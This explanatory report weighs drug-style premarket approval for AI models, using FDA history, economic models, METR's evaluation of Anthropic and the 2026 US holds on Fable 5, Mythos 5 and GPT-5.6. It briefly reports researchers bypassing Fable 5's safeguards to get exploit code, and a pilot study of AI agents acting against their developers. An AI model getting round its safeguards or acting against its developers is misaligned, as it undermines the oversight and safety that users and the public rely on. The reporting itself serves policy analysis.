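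Access widened considerably in October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company argued that some evidence must stay private because it could help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, but that evaluators could examine this evidence on the public's behalf. It also said that evaluators need, among other things, expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company.

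The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Such a pace would itself be a problem for an approval agency, because evidence about one model would become outdated in about half the time.

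The public cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, these included measures of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow Anthropic down.

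The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. This shows how much outside evaluation depends on the goodwill of the company being evaluated, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Some reports are less heavily redacted. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

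The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them as a condition of getting it at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which could give lawmakers the full evidence without making it public.

Drug approval shows that confidential evidence and independent review can coexist. The FDA protects manufacturers' trade secrets, but a manufacturer that redacts information the agency needs cannot expect approval. Manufacturers also cannot exclude a reviewer who asked difficult questions about an earlier application. An AI law could give a regulator the same access and independence without forcing developers to reveal their methods to competitors. The regulator would need secure facilities and staff who could understand the evidence, and outsiders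 would still have to trust its interpretation of evidence they could not see.

### Whether the methods are good enough to start with

Sceptics can object that approval requires a standard and that AI safety has no accepted one. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices would be meaningful. Without an accepted standard, two honest officials could reach opposite decisions from the same trial, and a company could not know in advance what it had to prove. The regulator could also favour some companies over others, or put off a decision by demanding another test.

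Supporters reply that drug regulation also began before testing methods were settled. The 1938 law required adequate safety tests by "all methods reasonably applicable" without naming the methods. Researchers did not publish the famous randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, until 1948. In 1962 Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" studies of effectiveness, but the FDA did not define that phrase in a regulation until 1970. Supporters can add that an AI developer has little commercial reason to run an uplift trial with 700 people unless a regulator requires one before the model's release.

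But the same history shows that early standards can stay weak for decades. A fixed test may be worse than a vague one if developers train their models to pass it. If developers and the agency agreed on the end point and the acceptable margin before each trial, as drug companies and the FDA do, this would address some of the sceptics' complaint about arbitrary decisions. The agency would still have to choose the margin, and the right choice depends on how much risk the public is willing to accept.

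Researchers could quickly learn whether a model's test scores predict how much it helps novices in a laboratory by running both kinds of study on several generations of models. If they do, fast tests could serve as surrogates for some of the slow trials. It is much harder to learn how well success in a supervised laboratory predicts success in a real attack, because researchers cannot run that experiment.

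## Weighing delay against prevented harm

A regulator working from imperfect tests will sometimes approve a harmful product (a false approval, or Type I error) or block a beneficial one (a false refusal, or Type II error). Delaying a beneficial product is a temporary false refusal, because people go without it while they wait. With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. For example, an agency could prevent all false approvals by refusing everything, but this would keep every beneficial product off the market.

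The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, that the FDA has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than holding back a good one. When a bad drug kills people, newspapers can name some of them and blame the agency. When the FDA holds back a good drug, people also die, but nobody can tell which of them it would have saved, so "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than patients would.

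Patients can draw attention to the harm caused by delay if they organise. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes for drugs that treat serious diseases.

An AI agency might even face more pressure to approve than to delay. A developer waiting for approval knows what it is unable to sell, and it can afford lobbyists. Some victims of a bad model would be hard to identify, such as applicants whom a hiring program wrongly rejected. But a cyberattack that closed hospitals would be as visible as any drug disaster, so the agency might be too strict about some dangers and too lax about others.

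### New drugs after 1962

Economists first tried to measure the losses from false refusals by studying the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, he used pre-1962 data to model how the number of new drugs depended on measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then used the model to forecast the number of new drugs after 1962, and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the law.

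According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one and caused a net loss of $300 million to $400 million a year through sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also concluded that the law had not achieved its purpose, which was to reduce the share of new drugs that were ineffective.

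The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changed in 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes of the fall in new drugs. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, toxicology had become more thorough and expensive, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

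Grabowski and his co-authors therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies faced the same scientific problems and had seen thalidomide's effects at first hand, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of the earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without stricter regulation, that regulation roughly halved the productivity of research. Using statistical models, they estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total rise over the decade.

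This is better evidence than Peltzman's, although it includes only two years of British data from before 1962. The main known biases would make the estimate too low, because regulation probably also caused part of the British decline. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules.

Grabowski and colleagues report that the average time from drug application to FDA approval also rose, from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Critics called the result a "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971, the number of new medicines available only in Britain was nearly four times the number available only in the United States.

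None of these studies settles whether the law did more good than harm, because a count of new drugs does not measure health. Peltzman's finding that the law screened out few useless drugs is also doubtful. He relied on experts who rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. But when the FDA reviewed the medicines it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about three in ten ineffective. Its review included combinations of old ingredients, which Peltzman's figure left out, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that patients were buying many medicines that did nothing for them.

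### Faster reviews and later safety problems

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency hired more reviewers with the money and accepted target dates in return. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate the value of faster drug review. It put the combined gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that drugs companies later withdrew caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years. The paper called that figure an extreme upper bound because the calculation attributed every withdrawal to faster review and assumed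 that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

The upper bound was probably too low. One of those drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis medicine that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those patients died, each losing about 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of 630,000 to 1 million life-years. A senior FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, but even a tenth of the lower figure would exceed the upper bound.

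Speed is less clearly to blame for the harm from Vioxx. The FDA approved the drug after a six-month priority review, but the first clear warning came from a trial of about 8,000 patients that reported in 2000, when the drug was already on sale. Another year spent reviewing the original data might not have exposed the danger, but a larger trial before approval might have.

Vioxx also shows that a regulator's average record can be misleading, because one mistaken approval of a product that millions of people use can outweigh the benefits of many correct decisions. A leading AI developer can reach more people with a new model in a week than ever took Vioxx, so an AI regulator's overall record could also depend on one or two decisions.

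The target dates may have caused mistakes. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems after approval than drugs the FDA took longer to review. This is hard to explain by difficult cases taking longer and piling up at the deadline, because the most difficult cases should also be common among the drugs that missed it, and those did better. FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2012 Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found that approvals bunched just before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems.

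### How strict approval should be

The FDA normally allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argued that this figure should depend on the disease. They estimated the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, using national data on the death and disability each disease causes. They also counted the harm to trial participants who receive an ineffective treatment. They then looked for the trial size and passing mark that would minimize the total expected harm.

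For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 23.9 to 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2 to 1.5%, which means the FDA's standard was too lenient. An earlier version with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

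Suppose companies run trials of 100 drugs, half of which work. Each trial has the usual 80% chance of recognising a drug that works. With a 2.5% threshold, the FDA would approve 40 good drugs and about 1 useless one. If it raised the threshold to 25% without changing the size of the trials, it would approve about 49 good drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones. Patients who are certain to die without treatment might welcome nine more effective drugs even if eleven more useless ones were approved too. For a mild illness, the side effects of the useless drugs could easily outweigh the gain.

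The same reasoning supports different standards for different AI products. A symptom checker for a region with no doctors should face an easier test than one that competes with a good telephone service. But the method needs numbers for both errors, approving a harmful product and holding back a useful one, and Isakov and colleagues could take theirs from records of deaths. It also works best when the people who benefit from a lenient decision also bear the risk, but a general-purpose model can endanger people who never use it.

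### Review times and release dates

By late 2026, leading developers were improving their models faster than the FDA reviews most drugs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later, with Fable 5.1 in between. The table shows when Fable 5 would have received a decision if Anthropic had applied for approval on 9 June and the agency had met the FDA's usual review-time targets.

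| FDA route | Target | Decision on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) comparison with an existing device | 90 days | 7 September 2026 |
| De Novo review of a new kind of device | 150 days | 6 November 2026 |
| Full premarket approval of a device, without an outside panel | 180 days | 6 December 2026 |
| New drug, priority review | 8 months | 9 February 2027 |
| New drug, standard review | 12 months | 9 June 2027 |

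The drug targets are six and ten months, but for a drug with a new active ingredient the FDA starts counting only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The device targets exclude days when the FDA is waiting for the company to answer questions, so the real wait is often longer. Only the two lighter device routes would have produced a decision before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the De Novo decision would have come three days before the release.

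If the agency reviewed several versions at once and every review took six months, customers would always be using a model about six months old. The delay would grow with each release if developers had to wait for one decision before applying again, unless they skipped some versions. Critics who add up the delays for a whole series of models are therefore counting the same months more than once, except where reviews have to follow one another.

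If Fable 5.2 were delayed, customers would still have Fable 5.1, so they would lose only the difference between the two. That loss might be small for someone who drafts emails and large for someone who needs the new version to repair software under attack.

Phase 3 drug trials take one to four years, far longer than the FDA review that follows. An eight-week uplift trial of an AI model would add much less delay, especially if the developer ran it on a nearly finished version before training ended. An AI agency could therefore save more time by agreeing on tests with developers early than by reviewing the results quickly.

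### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for a review to be worthwhile. All the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that:

- a three-month review costs the public $3 billion in lost benefits;
- a dangerous model would do $500 billion of harm if released;
- the review catches half of all dangerous models.

If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, the review prevents an expected p × 0.5 × $500 billion of harm. It pays for itself if this exceeds the $3 billion cost:

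p > 3 ÷ (0.5 × 500) = 0.012, or 1.2%

If the regulator also refuses a share f of safe models, and each refusal costs a further $12 billion (a year of lost benefits at the same rate), the break-even chance rises to (3 + 12f) ÷ (250 + 12f).

| Figures | Review pays if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.2% |
| Harm of $50 billion | 12% |
| Harm of $5 trillion | 0.12% |
| Review catches 10% of dangerous models | 6% |
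| Review catches 90% | 0.7% |
| Regulator wrongly refuses 10% of safe models | 1.7% |
| Regulator wrongly refuses 50% of safe models | 3.5% |

Even a regulator that refused half of all safe models would raise the break-even chance only about threefold. Estimates of the harm could differ by a factor of 100, which would change the break-even chance by the same factor. The detection rate matters more than the refusal rate but less than the harm estimate, although a review that caught no dangerous models would be worthless however great the danger.

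The dispute therefore depends mainly on the expected harm from an unreviewed model, which is the chance of danger multiplied by the size of the harm. On the original figures, review pays for itself if the expected harm exceeds $6 billion per model. Someone who puts the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000 expects $50 million of harm, while someone who puts it at 5% expects $25 billion. Better tests would not settle their disagreement, because even a perfect review would need a 0.6% chance of danger to pay for itself, which is far above the lower estimate.

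A 1.2% chance of a $500 billion disaster is a pessimistic estimate if it applies to every model. If developers released 20 such models a year without review, the expected result would be a disaster of that size about every four years. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, which is weak evidence that the chance was lower for past models. By the arithmetic used for fatal car accidents, ruling out a 1.2% chance with 95% confidence would take about 250 comparable models without a disaster, and the next model may be more dangerous than any of them.

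The calculation also leaves out what happens after a refusal. If developers outside the regulator's reach soon released equivalents of half the dangerous models it stopped, the review would prevent only a quarter of the harm, and the break-even chance would double to 2.4%. However, developers who expect a review may fix dangerous models before they apply, which would benefit the public but not appear in the regulator's record of refusals.

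### When waiting is worth it

The calculation treats each AI model as a single decision, but the public can also learn while it waits. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may also lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot give it up even though it now does more harm than good. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

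Under these assumptions, a sector should adopt the new technology when

immediate gain > (chance of a disaster now) × (chance that the sector is then stuck) × (loss if it is)

The two economists considered an example in which the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Under these assumptions, even the safest sector should not adopt the new technology at the start unless it is at least 25% more productive than the old one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

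The faster a technology grows, the more slowly it should spread, because the harm it can do grows with its power. Also, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years reduces their total value relatively little.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are too uncertain to treat as forecasts. The 20% figure is twice the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such numbers are. The more lasting lesson is that the case for delay depends on irreversibility. If sectors could always go back, the right-hand side of the formula would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. This gives an economic reason to be stricter about releasing open weights, which nobody can recall, than about deploying a model on the developer's own servers.

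The result also depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) considers the case in which people discover harms mainly by using it. They then learn less by waiting, so faster adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it. Bad medical advice from a chatbot fits this case, because users can report it and the developer can correct it. A model that could help someone start an epidemic fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption better, since nobody wants to discover that danger through use.

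Neither model supports holding back every use equally. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when private companies ignore part of the harm they cause, a government can improve outcomes by temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors and allowing it in the others.

### How a veto changes the incentive to test

A veto also affects how much evidence companies produce. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for tests and a regulator that sees the results. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good. After each result, it can keep testing, apply for approval or give up.

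A stricter standard makes approval harder to reach, so the company gives up sooner when early results are bad. The regulator would like more testing but does not pay for it. Some good products get bad early results by chance, and the company abandons them.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 models each start with an even chance of being safe. The regulator approves a model once the evidence raises that chance to 90%, and developers give up if it falls to 30%. On average, the regulator approves 33 models, 30 safe and 3 dangerous. The other 67 never reach the market, although 20 of them are safe. Now suppose the regulator accepts 80% and developers, with approval easier to get, persist until the chance falls to 15%. The regulator would then approve 54 models, about 43 safe and 11 dangerous, and only 7 safe ones would be lost. Accepting more dangerous models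 to lose fewer safe ones might be an excellent trade for maths tutors but a terrible one for models that could help cause an epidemic.

Carpenter and Ezell's argument that approval makes firms test more is consistent with this. Under a higher standard, a company with a promising product has to collect more evidence, while a company with a doubtful one stops earlier.

Henry and Ottaviani also compared a regulator that sets its standard in advance with one that can always ask for another test. Both the regulator and the companies do better when the standard is set in advance. Companies do more research in that case, because the regulator chooses a somewhat easier standard than it would otherwise insist on, knowing that this will persuade them to keep testing.

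Their result about the veto itself is less favourable to approval. If testing and waiting cost nothing, a regulator that commits to a standard produces the best outcome. Once either is expensive enough, society does better with a weaker regulator that must decide on whatever evidence the company chooses to present. But the regulator in their basic model ignores the company's profits. When the economists modelled one that counts everyone's gains and losses, it sometimes did best by setting a tougher standard to discourage wasteful testing. The case for a veto is therefore stronger where tests are cheap compared with the harm at stake, which is more true of automated tests for dangerous knowledge than of a laboratory trial with 700 volunteers.

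### Lost benefits, small firms and foreign rivals

Opponents of approval for AI often cite the FDA as a warning. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, argues that officials could block life-saving medical AI on a hunch that it might one day give bad information. He notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 in 2024, while the number of drugs in testing had grown from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000.

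The fall of four approvals could be chance, since a count of around 50 can easily vary by seven from year to year. More drugs in testing should eventually lead to more approvals, but trials take years and most drugs fail them. Marchand's stronger examples are individual refusals, including that of a melanoma treatment that, by one estimate he quotes, could save 2,500 lives a year. Whether such a refusal was a mistake depends on whether the treatment works, which the FDA and the company dispute.

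Liability, like premarket approval, can discourage new products. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to hold more companies liable for injuries. Relying on lawsuits instead of approval would therefore also reduce innovation.

Approval would burden small firms most, because much of the cost of an application is fixed. Spending $10 million on tests and paperwork adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triples the cost of a $5 million one. Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to have fewer resources for rigorous reporting, and point out that banks and drug companies have departments for dealing with regulators. A threshold can exempt small developers, as Altman proposed. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug and usually waives the fee for a small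 company's first application, but a waiver helps less with the cost of the tests.

Castro warns that American companies would carry the burden of compliance while foreign competitors faced fewer constraints. If the nearest foreign rival is six months behind, a three-month review would halve an American developer's lead in the market. It would not necessarily halve the lead in research, because the developer could keep using the model internally during the review unless the law also covered internal use. A foreign company would have to pass the same review to sell openly in the United States, but it would still gain an advantage everywhere else.

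Supporters answer these objections with three tools from drug regulation. One is a deadline, which limits delay and makes it predictable. The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline works best when the agency has enough staff to meet it, since rushed approvals may be more likely to go wrong. Some AI reviews would take less time than a drug review, but the reviewers would need rare skills that AI companies pay very well for.

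An AI agency could also use priority review to move a model to the front of the queue if it offered an unusual benefit, such as finding security flaws before criminals do. The FDA can judge priority by asking whether a drug treats a serious disease better than existing drugs do. A general-purpose model could help with almost any good cause, so without a narrow test every developer would qualify.

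The third is provisional access. The FDA sometimes lets seriously ill patients take a drug before approval, and an AI agency could let vetted hospitals and security teams use a model during its review, as in the staged schemes that Britain and Utah have explored. In the break-even example, if those users accounted for two-thirds of the benefit, the cost of the delay would fall from $3 billion to $1 billion. Review would then be worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 0.4%, provided the early users did not leak or misuse the model. Developers might lose interest in finishing the tests once their best customers had access, as drug companies often have with studies they promised to do after approval. A provisional authorisation that expired on a fixed date would give them a reason to finish.

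## What happened when governments held back AI models

Two governments have made the public wait for AI models. In June 2026, the United States restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for about two to three weeks each, although no American law requires approval. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess and register their chatbots before launching them to the public.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

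The first restriction of 2026 was a company's own choice. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but declined to release it to the public because of the risk. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Neither decision required approval from outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had moved from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

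Mythos also started the argument in the White House that led to Hassett's remark about models being "proven safe". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's testing office, CAISI, soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its own policy, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

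President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it. He said he disliked parts of it and feared it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026). The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

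### An order that disclaims licensing

Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things. They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, along with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers:

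- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order's 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a review before public release. The public could wait longer than 30 days if only the partners can use the model for a while after that. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because of the information it could give about pathogens.

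Under the order, nothing in section 3 shall be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section, but it is not a promise not to block models, because section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the spirit of the order.

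On paper, the review was far from premarket approval, because a developer could ignore it, or could release its model if the government said nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

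### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used one of those other powers ten days later. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness.

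On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered immigrants in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad.

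Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the letter took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available and that the company complained it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

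The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

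Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the withdrawal to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them.

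Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Several of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same weaknesses as Fable 5. All the models, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If Anthropic's results are right, attackers could still get elsewhere anything the shutdown denied them.

These are the company's own tests, and they address only part of the government's concern. A bypass that unlocks a routine task might lead to one that unlocks more, and Anthropic itself thought this one was worth fixing. It also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but it is hard to see why this one justified withdrawing the model from everybody when the developer could repair it. The government may have had classified reasons,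 but it published no technical assessment that would let outsiders judge.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had made such a request before a model came out.

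OpenAI agreed to the request and gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. The company complied because it saw this as the quickest way to a broad release.

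On 7 July, a source told Axios that the Trump administration had cleared OpenAI's GPT 5.6 (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days late.

| Model | What held it back | Length of the wait | Reason given | Assessment the government published | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own decision | 63 days until a public model of the same class | Hacking ability | None; the decision was private | None |
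| Fable 5 | Commerce Department letter | 19 days, after 3 days on sale | National security; a bypass of its safeguards | None | To the head of the bureau that sent the letter |
| Mythos 5 | The same letter | 14 days for the first American organisations, longer for others | National security | None | The same |
| GPT-5.6 | White House request | 13 days | Security concerns | None | None, since there was no order |

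Companies have weaker rights of appeal against export controls than against drug refusals, which a drug company can take to a federal court of appeals. Export regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that sent the letter. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action. OpenAI had even less to challenge than Anthropic, because the government had only made a request and OpenAI had formally agreed to it.

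All these waits were much shorter than the FDA's 90-day target for comparing a new device with an old one. But they are a poor guide to how long a proper review would take, because Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before its release, OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, and the officials handled only two companies. Fable 5's customers could also still use Opus 4.8 while they waited.

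The timing may have been the more damaging part of the Fable case. A customer who has never had a model can wait for it without rewriting anything. Fable 5's customers had three days to start building on it and then lost it within hours. In this respect, a rule that requires approval before release disrupts customers less than a power to withdraw a model later, even if both keep it off the market for the same 19 days.

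The letter barred only foreigners from using the model, but it had the effect of a worldwide ban because the developer could not check users' nationality online. Officials who want a partial restriction have to choose a limit that the developer can enforce, such as a list of approved organisations. They did this for the return of Mythos 5 and for GPT-5.6.

### The administration's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a news story that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and added that CAISI was the office that assessed models.

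Kessler acknowledged that no other department had formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require it. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they need not approve the letter that creates the licensing requirement. The bureau therefore needs fewer signatures to stop a model than to allow it. This makes sense in an emergency, when speed matters, but the restriction lasted 18 days, long enough to bring in the other departments.

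Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order. He also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He was in effect arguing for a flexible system in which the government reviews models by agreement and keeps a little-used legal power in reserve. That has some appeal for new dangers, since officials could act in June on a problem that no statute had foreseen, but the threat of using that power means the reviews are no longer purely voluntary.

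### Two critics from opposite sides

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the new practice unfavourably with an FDA for AI, which libertarians usually oppose. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, considers drug-style approval deeply flawed, but credits it with basing decisions on technical grounds, publishing the reasons, allowing appeals and keeping to limits set by Congress. In the summer of 2026, nobody outside the government could say why it had judged the models too dangerous to sell and then safe enough.

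The Fable case gives less support to Londoño's charge that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks, and Londoño himself mentions its claim that officials had tested the model and given assurances. The case suggests instead that cooperation did not protect a developer from a sudden ban. Kessler's remark about tools is better evidence for the threat Londoño describes.

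The progressive Center for American Progress reached a similar verdict in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models. It objects to a president holding that power alone and in secret, which leaves room for political favouritism. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn a restriction.

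"De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 case better than the Fable one. OpenAI had a finished model and a launch date, but waited for the government to approve the release. Anthropic released its models without formal approval and the government stopped them afterwards, which shows a power to block models rather than license them. A developer that has watched both cases has good reason to wait for clearance even if nobody asks it to. If developers make a habit of waiting, government approval becomes a normal step before release.

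On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked for answers within 30 days to questions including what the standards are for restricting a model, what legal authority applies, which officials are responsible and how a decision can be appealed. One question concerned changes that officials had informally asked a developer to make in connection with an export control, and such changes might leave no public record.

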